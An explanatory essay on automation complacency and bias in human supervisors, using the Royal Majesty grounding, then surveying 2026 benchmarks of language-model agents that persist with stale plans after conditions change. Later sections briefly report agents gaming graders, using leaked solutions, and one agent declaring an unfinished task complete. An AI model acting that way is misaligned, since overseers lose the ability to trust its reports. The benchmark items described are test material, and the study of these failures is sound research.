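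Taking over is also harder than it looks, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a chemical plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Operators who ran plants by hand also used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to prepare like this, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

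Bainbridge argued that if designers chose a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, then nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Only that judgement can reveal a lapsed assumption, because the computer is still following its rules correctly. But it requires knowledge of the outside world, and operators in a control room may have little of that. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can.

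The remedies proposed in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) included alarms, regular periods of manual control and simulator practice, though simulators can't reproduce faults that no one has anticipated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. She also suspected that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

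For her paper, Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes one result that supports her, from Wickens and Kessel, who found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who watched an automatic controller run it.

### Complacency and bias in the laboratory

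Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, tested whether an automated system's steady reliability makes people worse at noticing its failures. Participants, who were not pilots, did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator: keeping a marker on target with a joystick, managing the fuel, and supervising an automatic system that detected and corrected engine malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any the automation missed.

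For some participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both arrangements averaged about 72 per cent, so any difference between the groups had to come from whether reliability varied. Participants with variable automation caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 per cent for those with constant automation. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

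When supervising the engine was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently under either arrangement. This fits poorly with Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for long. The participants stopped watching well when other work competed for their attention and the automation gave them no reason to worry. The experiment did not settle whether the same holds in real control rooms, because its automation missed a failure every few minutes, while the operators Bainbridge had in mind might wait months for one.

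Automation bias is easier to show when people have good evidence that contradicts the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that the students knew were always right. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was highly reliable, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action.

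| Situation | Students without the aid | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed | Responded to 97% of these events | Responded to 59% |
| The aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted | Had no recommendation to follow | Followed it 65% of the time |

Researchers call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and an error of commission when a person acts wrongly on the aid's advice. A lapsed assumption can produce either. Doctors in Boston who had come to expect the amiodarone alert received none, which made omissions more likely. ArriveCAN sent false quarantine notices, which could lead people into errors of commission. The students had little at stake and were new to the aid, so the percentages probably do not apply to a hospital or a cockpit.

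*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the automation did more, people performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but they performed worse and knew less about the situation when it failed. The losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

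Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how much a failure costs. Suppose, for example, that an aid raises the share of ordinary cases that people handle correctly from 90 to 99 per cent, but lowers the share of its own failures that they catch from 80 to 40 per cent. If $q$ is the share of cases in which the aid fails and every mistake costs the same, the aid is worth having when

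$$0.09\,(1-q) > 0.40\,q$$

which is true as long as $q$ is below about 18 per cent. If a missed failure costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent. An owner who worked out $q$ from the aid's past record could be on the right side of the limit for years and then, when conditions changed, on the wrong side without knowing it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained complacency and bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. They proposed that a person with several tasks moves attention away from the one that a reliable machine seems to be handling. Sometimes the person doesn't look at the other evidence at all, and sometimes they look without taking it in, much as most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

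Their review also found that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. Not all the experiments support so strong a conclusion. Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Letting people see an automated aid fail also appears to help much more than telling them to be careful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who experienced failures of the aid during training checked it more carefully afterwards, although some still followed wrong advice.

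### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, Massachusetts, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The weather was clear and the sea calm. The ship was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the accident.

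The ship found her position with a GPS receiver, whose antenna stood on the roof above the bridge. Degani, in a chapter on the grounding, writes that the antenna cable hung loose in a place where technicians went fairly routinely. Crew members had also painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable came away from the antenna, and investigators never established why. The connection returned for a few minutes and then failed for the rest of the voyage.

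Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the bridge console. It could also have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark dead-reckoning data as invalid, and assumed that any connected device would read the mark. The autopilot's software never read it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a receiver identifying itself as GPS would send only satellite positions, and that a failed one would send blanks or stop sending.

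As a check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now doing the same calculation with the same inputs, so the two positions were almost identical. Neither calculation allowed for the wind and current that were pushing the ship west-southwest. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 and a half hours, an average sideways speed of only half a knot.

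The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, an independent source of position that uses radio stations on land and was working throughout. Near Bermuda, officers expected the two systems to agree to within a mile. At half a knot, the error would have exceeded a mile after about two hours. But the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and could not compare them.

The captain required the officers to plot a position on the paper chart every hour. They did, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver without attending to the letters "SOL" and "DR" on the same screen, though all of them knew what the letters meant. Bainbridge's remark about writing down numbers applies here. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared GPS with Loran-C from time to time, and the chief officer recalled a difference of about a mile at 5 and 6 pm on the last day. The ship must have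 been much further off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

On the last evening, the ship should have entered shipping lanes marked by a line of buoys, the first two called BA and BB.

| Time on 10 June | Cue | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 pm | A radar target appeared when and where the chief officer expected the BA buoy | He took it for BA, though glare from the sun kept him from seeing it |
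| About 8:30 pm | A lookout reported a yellow light to port | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| Soon afterwards | Both lookouts reported several high red lights to port | He acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| About 8:42 pm | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from the planned route | Investigators could not establish whether he heard the call |
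| By 9:45 pm | The BB buoy had not appeared | He told the captain that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 10:10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | He acknowledged the report, and the ship sailed through it |
| About 10:20 pm | The ship suddenly veered and leaned over | He switched to manual steering |
| 10:25 pm | The ship ran aground | |

The radar target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. By coincidence, it appeared at the time, bearing and distance the chief officer had predicted for BA. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer later said he had reported the BB buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and because the radar had perhaps not reflected it.

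The captain repeatedly telephoned or visited the bridge, asked about both buoys, and looked at the chart and the electronic map. But the chart, the map and his officers' confidence all depended on the same GPS receiver. On his last visit, about 15 minutes before the grounding, everything he looked at showed the ship on course.

The depth sounder's alarm could also have prevented the grounding. It normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but crews set the limit to zero in harbour to stop it sounding constantly. After the accident, investigators found it still at zero. That setting assumed the ship was in port, and once the ship went to sea the assumption lapsed and the alarm was useless. At 3 metres, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

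The officers also had a reason to take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the GPS was working. In earlier months, they had often seen the GPS signal fail briefly, which they called "chopping". When this happened, the map jumped about and the autopilot's position alarm usually went off. They had learned to expect an alarm when the GPS data was bad, and on this voyage none sounded. The NTSB described this reliance on the alarm as a primary/backup inversion, Wiener and Curry's term for when people stop watching the main indicator and wait for the alarm that was only supposed to back it up.

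The manufacturer warned in the autopilot's instructions that a navigator who oversaw a faultless system might lose interest in overseeing it, and suggested automating the supervision too as the next stage of development. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident. He had trained on the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under their supervision, so he had probably had little practice with malfunctions.

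A similar accident nearly happened on 4 May 2022, when the cargo ship *Rosco Poplar* approached a narrow channel through the Great Barrier Reef with a faulty GPS unit. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) reports that a marine pilot, a local navigator who guides ships through difficult waters, prevented it from running aground at the last minute.

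### Whether complacency explains anything

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes of the *Royal Majesty* accident, followed by poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Many researchers would dispute that order, and some would object to calling overreliance, or complacency, a cause at all.

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not show that a supervisor was complacent. A supervisor with other work cannot check everything constantly, and even one who checks at the optimal rate will miss things. Researchers can call a supervisor complacent only if they know the optimal rate and the supervisor checks less often than that.

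A simple model shows what they meant. Suppose a guard at the laboratory checks the site controller every $T$ hours, each check costs $c$, failures start at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and an undetected failure costs $D$ per hour. A failure waits half an interval, on average, before the guard finds it, so the total cost per hour is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda D T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

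$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda D}}$$

Suppose a guard's check takes one minute, a failure starts once every 1,000 hours, and each hour of undetected failure does as much harm as losing 20 minutes of the guard's time. The best interval between checks is then $\sqrt{2/(0.001 \times 20)} = 10$ hours. If a fault appears for three hours and clears itself, a guard who checks every 10 hours will miss it 70 per cent of the time, and a careless guard who checks every 20 hours will miss it 85 per cent of the time. An investigator who knows only that the guard missed the fault can therefore hardly tell whether the guard was careless.

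Under the model, checking a reliable machine less often can also be sensible. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks grows to 100 hours. But the estimate of the failure rate, $\lambda$, comes from past experience. When conditions change and an assumption lapses, the failure rate may jump, and the guard will still be checking only as often as suited the old rate.

By this standard, the watch on the *Royal Majesty* probably checked too little. The ship had been in service for three years. If her officers had spent one minute of every hour comparing GPS with Loran-C, even in port, the checks would have taken about 440 hours in total. Preventing a $7 million loss would have made each of those hours worth about $16,000. If such a failure happened only once in 30 years, each hour of checking would still have been worth about $1,600. This calculation relies on hindsight,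 but the officers were already walking to the chart room every hour, and comparing independent sources of position was ordinary seamanship.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, argued that complacency and several related terms are folk models, everyday labels that sound like explanations. If an investigator says that a crew missed a signal because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, the label adds nothing. No observation could prove it wrong, and it is easily stretched to cover very different events. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied Bainbridge's idea to their own field, arguing that its main tools (training, procedures, design and automation) can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

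Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to this criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that the concepts in their title are distinct from one another, that researchers can measure them separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and that many experiments support them. Complacency is harder to defend this way than workload, which has several independent measures. But Bahner and colleagues counted how many of the necessary readings people checked before accepting an aid's diagnosis, which comes close to the standard Moray and Inagaki set.

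The charge of circularity is much stronger against accident reports than against experiments. In the 1993 study, the researchers chose which participants would have automation of constant reliability, and that choice changed how many failures people caught, though it could have made no difference. An investigator who calls a ship's officer complacent has no comparison group and may be inferring the complacency from the accident.

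Woods and others who study automation surprises look first at what the machine allowed people to see. When the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver lost the satellites, the display on the central console did not change in any way the officers could perceive. The automation was clearly "silent" in Dekker and Woods's sense. On earlier voyages, the same officers noticed and responded to bad GPS data when an alarm sounded, which supports this view. Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled one. With a continuous alarm, the crew would very likely have found the fault within an hour of leaving Bermuda.

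A silent display does not explain the last two hours, because the yellow light, the red lights and the missing buoy were evidence that did not depend on the console. The lookouts reported what they saw, but the second officer trusted the map over this evidence. Automation bias fairly describes that choice, though it doesn't fully explain it. As a recent arrival, he may also have been reluctant to tell the captain that he had missed a buoy.

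The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. If the trouble is inattention, a shipping company might discipline or retrain its officers, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect this to help much. If the trouble is the display, manufacturers have to change their equipment. The NTSB recommended both kinds of remedy, including formal training and better watchkeeping, alarms that continue until somebody silences them, and systems that compare independent receivers.

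### People supervising AI systems

Recent experiments have found similar errors in people who work with AI, though most tested how people respond to wrong advice rather than to a change in the world. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others.

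The doctors' training had taught them to evaluate AI output critically, so the result agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that instruction does not remove the bias. But no group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. An aid that is wrong in half of all cases is also far less reliable than one a hospital would knowingly use. A more reliable aid would make fewer errors, but judging by the evidence from 1993, its users might catch a smaller share of them.

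Other studies concern Bainbridge's point about fading skill. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without software assistance before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This drop would be expected if doctors had begun to rely on the highlighting. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

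In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the unassisted group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill a person would need to supervise the assistant's work. The study tested people shortly after a single task, so it does not show whether the gap lasts.

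Tan and colleagues study "silent reliability degradation", which is closer to a lapsed assumption. The automation becomes less reliable without any announcement, and its operators have to infer this from a few scattered errors, some of them due to chance, while they carry on with their work. This is a statistical problem as well as a psychological one. If an assistant's error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, a person who reviews 50 of its answers at the new rate will find no errors about 22 per cent of the time, since $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$. At the old rate, they would find at least one error about 39 per cent of the time. Even a perfectly attentive supervisor could not reliably tell the two rates apart from a sample that size.

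### What accident reviews can show

Accident reviews cover real operations rather than the short, artificial tasks used in experiments, but they are worse at isolating causes. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990* (1994), the NTSB re-examined 37 airline accidents in which it had found that the crew's actions played a part, and identified 302 errors. In 31 of the 37 accidents (84 per cent), crew members had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake.

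This shows that poor monitoring is common in accidents of this kind, and it gave airlines a good reason to train for it. It does not show how much poor monitoring raises the risk, because the review contains no uneventful flights. Suppose monitoring is equally poor on a share $p$ of ordinary flights. The risk of an accident with poor monitoring, relative to the risk with good monitoring, is then approximately

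$$\frac{31}{6} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If monitoring is poor on one ordinary flight in ten, the lapses multiply the risk by about 46, and if it is poor on half of them, by about 5. If it is poor on 84 per cent, monitoring makes no difference. Airlines could estimate this share, $p$, by having observers record the same lapses on normal flights.

The 37 cases also include only accidents that the NTSB had already blamed partly on the crew, so crashes that a vigilant crew prevented are missing. Most of the lapses the NTSB counted were failures to catch another person's error. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how well people supervise machines.

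Reviewers can also attribute the same accident to different causes. The *Royal Majesty* investigators cited a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 per cent and equipment poorly designed for human use to a third. An accident in which an officer misunderstood a confusing receiver could count towards either figure, or both.

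## Language-model agents that keep to a plan after conditions change

A language-model agent has only the text that its tools return, whereas an officer on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* could look out of the window. The agent needs that text both to carry out its task and to tell whether its plan still suits the situation. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested how well agents do this by changing the conditions of a task while keeping its goal the same.

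### How an agent works

An agent is a language model in a loop with ordinary software. The model receives a task and a log of everything so far, and produces some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command and adds the result to the log. The model then receives the longer log and produces the next step. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, divide each step into reasoning $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and a result $o_t$. If $L_{t-1}$ is the log before step $t$, the log after it is

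$$L_t = (L_{t-1},\; r_t,\; a_t,\; o_t)$$

and $L_0$ holds only the task and the first observation.

The log serves as the agent's process model. Suppose the laboratory's owners ask an agent to arrange a delivery through the south door. At step 2, the agent looks up the door's status, and the result "open until 6 pm" enters the log. The agent spends the next 30 steps comparing suppliers. During that time the door is locked because of a leak, but the agent still books the delivery for 5 pm. A conventional program might store the door's status in one place and replace it with each new reading. The log keeps every reading, and it gets a new one only if the agent checks the door again.

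The door's status is stale state, like the outdated check in AWS's cloud software. Other assumptions never appear in the log. For example, an agent may save its results to a folder without checking that it has permission, because such folders were nearly always writable in the examples it learned from.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures into seven categories, one of which includes failures to detect changes. In its example, somebody renames the columns of a database, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names because it never rereads the structure. Some queries fail, but others return wrong results without any error.

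Researchers had seen a simpler version of this problem in game-playing software. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it and kept going right. They described this as learning the wrong goal. It also fits the pattern of a lapsed assumption, since running right had earned the reward only because the coin was there.

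### Breaking one assumption at a time

The CoinRun researchers knew which assumption to break, but a language-model agent's assumptions are harder to find because two agents can do the same task in different ways and rely on different things. Singh and colleagues built AGNI, a program that starts from a successful run and identifies what it relied on.

AGNI takes a task that an automatic grader can mark, such as counting the errors in a set of files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times, and AGNI discards it if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then examines the attempts and lists conditions that they relied on but the instructions did not guarantee. These concern what the agent will find, which tools it can use, what it may do, and how the computer will respond. GPT-5.5 proposes ways to make one of these conditions false and writes the change into the task's environment, along with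 a new solution. The instructions and the grader stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

AGNI keeps the changed task only if the new solution passes and the original one fails. GPT-5.5 then makes eight fresh attempts and must succeed at least once. A further check rejects the task if any successful run shows no sign of adapting or if the model tries to cheat the grader in any run.

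In one task, the agent has to start a server that keeps running in the background. Successful runs used nohup, a standard command. In the changed version, nohup fails to start the server, although starting it directly still works. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error, dropped nohup and finished the task. In another, it kept trying commands that used nohup and failed every test.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each version. The table gives success rates before and after the change. The difference, which they call the adaptation gap, is in brackets.

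| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 → 79.7 (9.1) | 93.2 → 71.7 (21.5) | 97.0 → 74.5 (22.5) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9 → 46.6 (29.3) | 65.0 → 39.5 (25.5) | 94.5 → 61.9 (32.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8 → 61.4 (12.4) | 83.6 → 58.3 (25.3) | 92.7 → 74.7 (18.0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0 → 54.0 (12.0) | 70.2 → 49.3 (20.8) | 89.4 → 74.2 (15.1) |
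| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0 → 13.3 (14.7) | 52.7 → 17.6 (35.1) | 78.6 → 29.4 (49.2) |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0 → 16.6 (23.4) | 48.3 → 16.6 (31.7) | 71.9 → 35.5 (36.4) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1 → 6.9 (14.3) | 32.4 → 10.3 (22.1) | 64.5 → 23.6 (40.9) |
| Average | 56.2 → 39.8 (16.5) | 63.6 → 37.6 (26.0) | 84.1 → 53.4 (30.7) |

Every model did worse after the change, and performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but more than 12 points below both after it.

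The gap can understate the decline of a weak model, because a model cannot lose more successes than it had. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gap is 14.3 points for Mistral-Large-3 and 29.3 for GPT-5.4-mini, but Mistral-Large-3 lost about two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost less than 40 per cent.

The selection of tasks also affects the figures. AGNI includes only changes that defeat the original solution, so the gap does not measure how often changes in real software would stop an agent, since many would not affect its task. On the other hand, AGNI excludes most of the changed tasks that GPT-5.5 would rarely solve. If its true success rate on a task is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is only $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34$ per cent. This probably makes GPT-5.5 look better than it is, so comparisons among the other six models are more reliable.

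The assumptions also came from GPT-5.5's runs, but other models nearly always shared them. Between 90.7 and 99.0 per cent of runs on the changed tasks touched the part that had changed, and at most 2.7 per cent succeeded by going around it.

### From noticing a change to revising the plan

An agent might fail a changed task because it cannot do the new version, or because it never works out what changed. To separate these, Singh and colleagues ran the Endless Terminals tasks again with a sentence in the instructions that stated the change but gave no advice on handling it. They then calculated how much of the gap this closed:

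$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

On average, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the drop in their success rates, with a range of 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. For example, a model whose success rate had fallen from 90 to 60 per cent would return to about 81.5 per cent with an average recovery. The agents could therefore do most of the changed tasks when they knew about the changes. Part of the benefit may come from never starting on the wrong plan, which is easier than abandoning one halfway.

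The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label each run by how far the agent got in dealing with the change. The table compares two models on the Endless Terminals tasks, with the grader's results in the last row.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

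GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each missed the change in about a fifth of runs. When they recognised it, GPT-5.5 nearly always moved to a new plan, while Grok-4.20 did so about 60% of the time. Better diagnosis would therefore have helped Grok-4.20 more than better detection. The models that adapted poorly also retried failed approaches more often and gave up sooner. They took less than one extra step on average on the changed tasks, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the models that adapted well.

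One run of GPT-OSS-120B shows how an agent can notice a problem and still fail. The task was to create three files, one for each software release in a list. In the changed version, the list's header appeared a second time, and the agent's script treated it as a fourth release. The agent saw that there were four files and blamed a blank line without checking the list. It tried to delete the extra file but used the wrong name, saw that there were still four files, and declared the task complete.

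The strongest model made similar mistakes. In another task, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as "ERROR". The changed version stored the text in a format that put an extra byte between letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the counts of zero as suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported them. In a run of GPT-5.4-mini, the agent inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts.

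GPT-5.5 was labelling its own runs as well as its competitors', and may have found its own style of reasoning more convincing. But the last row of the table, which comes from a grader that uses fixed scripts, shows an even larger difference between the two models. Labels from a language model can also agree well with people's. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared a model's labels with those of experts on 40 runs and found an agreement of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.61. But that study used different labels, so its result does not show that GPT-5.5's labels are reliable.

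More reasoning between steps usually helped. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### Training agents on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to success more likely. They used a common method, GRPO, and a newer one, ECHO, and tested the results on Endless Terminals tasks that were not used in training.

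| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| Original tasks only, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| Original tasks only, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| Original tasks and changed versions of other tasks, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| Original and changed versions of the same tasks, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
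| The same pairs, with a label for each action, GRPO | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary GRPO training made the model much better at the original tasks and widened the gap between its success on original and changed tasks. The share of successes it lost when a task changed (last column) stayed the same. Replacing half of the original training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks and barely reduced performance elsewhere.

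In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This helped further, perhaps because choosing a label makes the model less likely to repeat a failed command automatically. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels added less than a point at best, and one scheme cut success on changed tasks to 25.1 per cent.

AGNI produced the changes used in both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned the kinds of change AGNI makes. The gains on TB-Lite, a different collection, were small in absolute terms. Success on changed tasks rose from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent with the paired tasks.

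### Changes in the middle of a task

In AGNI's tasks, the change is already in place when the agent starts. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that happen while the agent is working. Each of its 227 tasks contains a condition and an effect on the environment. When the condition becomes true, the software applies the effect, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

In one example, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic. It checks the clinic's hours, assigns a refrigerated vehicle and dispatches it. An emergency then shortens the clinic's hours and brings the delivery deadline forward from 5 pm to 10 am. To succeed, the agent has to cancel the first delivery and send a faster vehicle by a direct route. Other tasks have no solution after the change, and the agent should tell the user so.

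Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 35.39 per cent. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
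| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.9% | 20.4% | 15.3% | 45.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 5.1% |

A low score could simply mean that the tasks are hard, so Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and tested four models on the unchanging versions. All four did better, and their ranking was substantially different. The changes therefore account for some of the difficulty, but the 35.39 per cent score reflects the difficulty of the whole task.

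Hui and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and found that a dominant failure was "stale-state execution", in which the agent keeps acting on the situation as it was before conditions changed, often by calling the same tool again with nearly the same details. In one run, the agent kept trying a route after a blockage had closed it. Other agents saw the error but misread it, for example by mistaking a new regulation for a technical fault. Others made a sensible change but never checked whether it was enough.

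These tasks are also artificial, and some may be faulty. A language model generated them. In the insulin task, for example, the printed plan asks for delivery before 8 am to a clinic that opens at 8 am, while the checklist accepts arrival before 10 am. Three people reviewed the final tasks and may have removed this one, but any similar mistakes that remain would lower every model's score. Fixed code grades the solvable tasks, and a language model grades the impossible ones. An agent that gives up easily has an advantage on the impossible tasks.

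That advantage matters for a small model that Hui and colleagues trained on tasks from the same pipeline. They had another model edit the training runs to remove blind retries and add fresh checks after each change. The trained model's overall score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 per cent, but about 7 of the 17 points gained came from the impossible tasks, which make up only 13 per cent of the set. The editing clearly made the model more efficient. Before the final round of reinforcement learning, the model trained on edited runs averaged 15.3 tool calls per task and scored two points higher than one trained on unedited runs, which averaged 32.7 calls.

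In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a game in which they moved around a grid to collect three keys and leave by a door. The agent could see only nearby squares and had to use energy to scan further. The environment shifted every 25 steps, and at step 100 the agent's movements became less reliable. On the smallest grid, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, won 50 per cent of games.

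The stronger models scanned mostly in the first few steps and then almost stopped. Scanning early makes sense on an unfamiliar map, and a player who has found the keys has less reason to scan. But if conditions shift after the agent stops scanning, its information is out of date. The experiment provides little evidence about the change at step 100, because the four stronger models' winning games lasted only 23 to 85 steps on average.

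### Useful information that agents see and ignore

Agents can also overlook help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the environments of three existing tests and recorded whether agents saw them and whether they used them. In two of the tests, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps, it was a command described on its help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers tested three models, with ten attempts at each task.

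| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

An agent might ignore a leaked solution because using it would be cheating or because it looks like a trap. To test this, Engländer and colleagues used a language model, GLM-4.7, to classify the reasoning of two of the agents in runs where they saw a solution but did not use it. GLM-4.7 found no cases of suspicion. In 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of these runs, depending on the model and test, the agent stated a preference for its own approach, which is the category closest to an objection to cheating. On AppWorld, the reasoning contained no mention of the solution in 78 per cent of these runs by one model and 99.6 per cent by the other.

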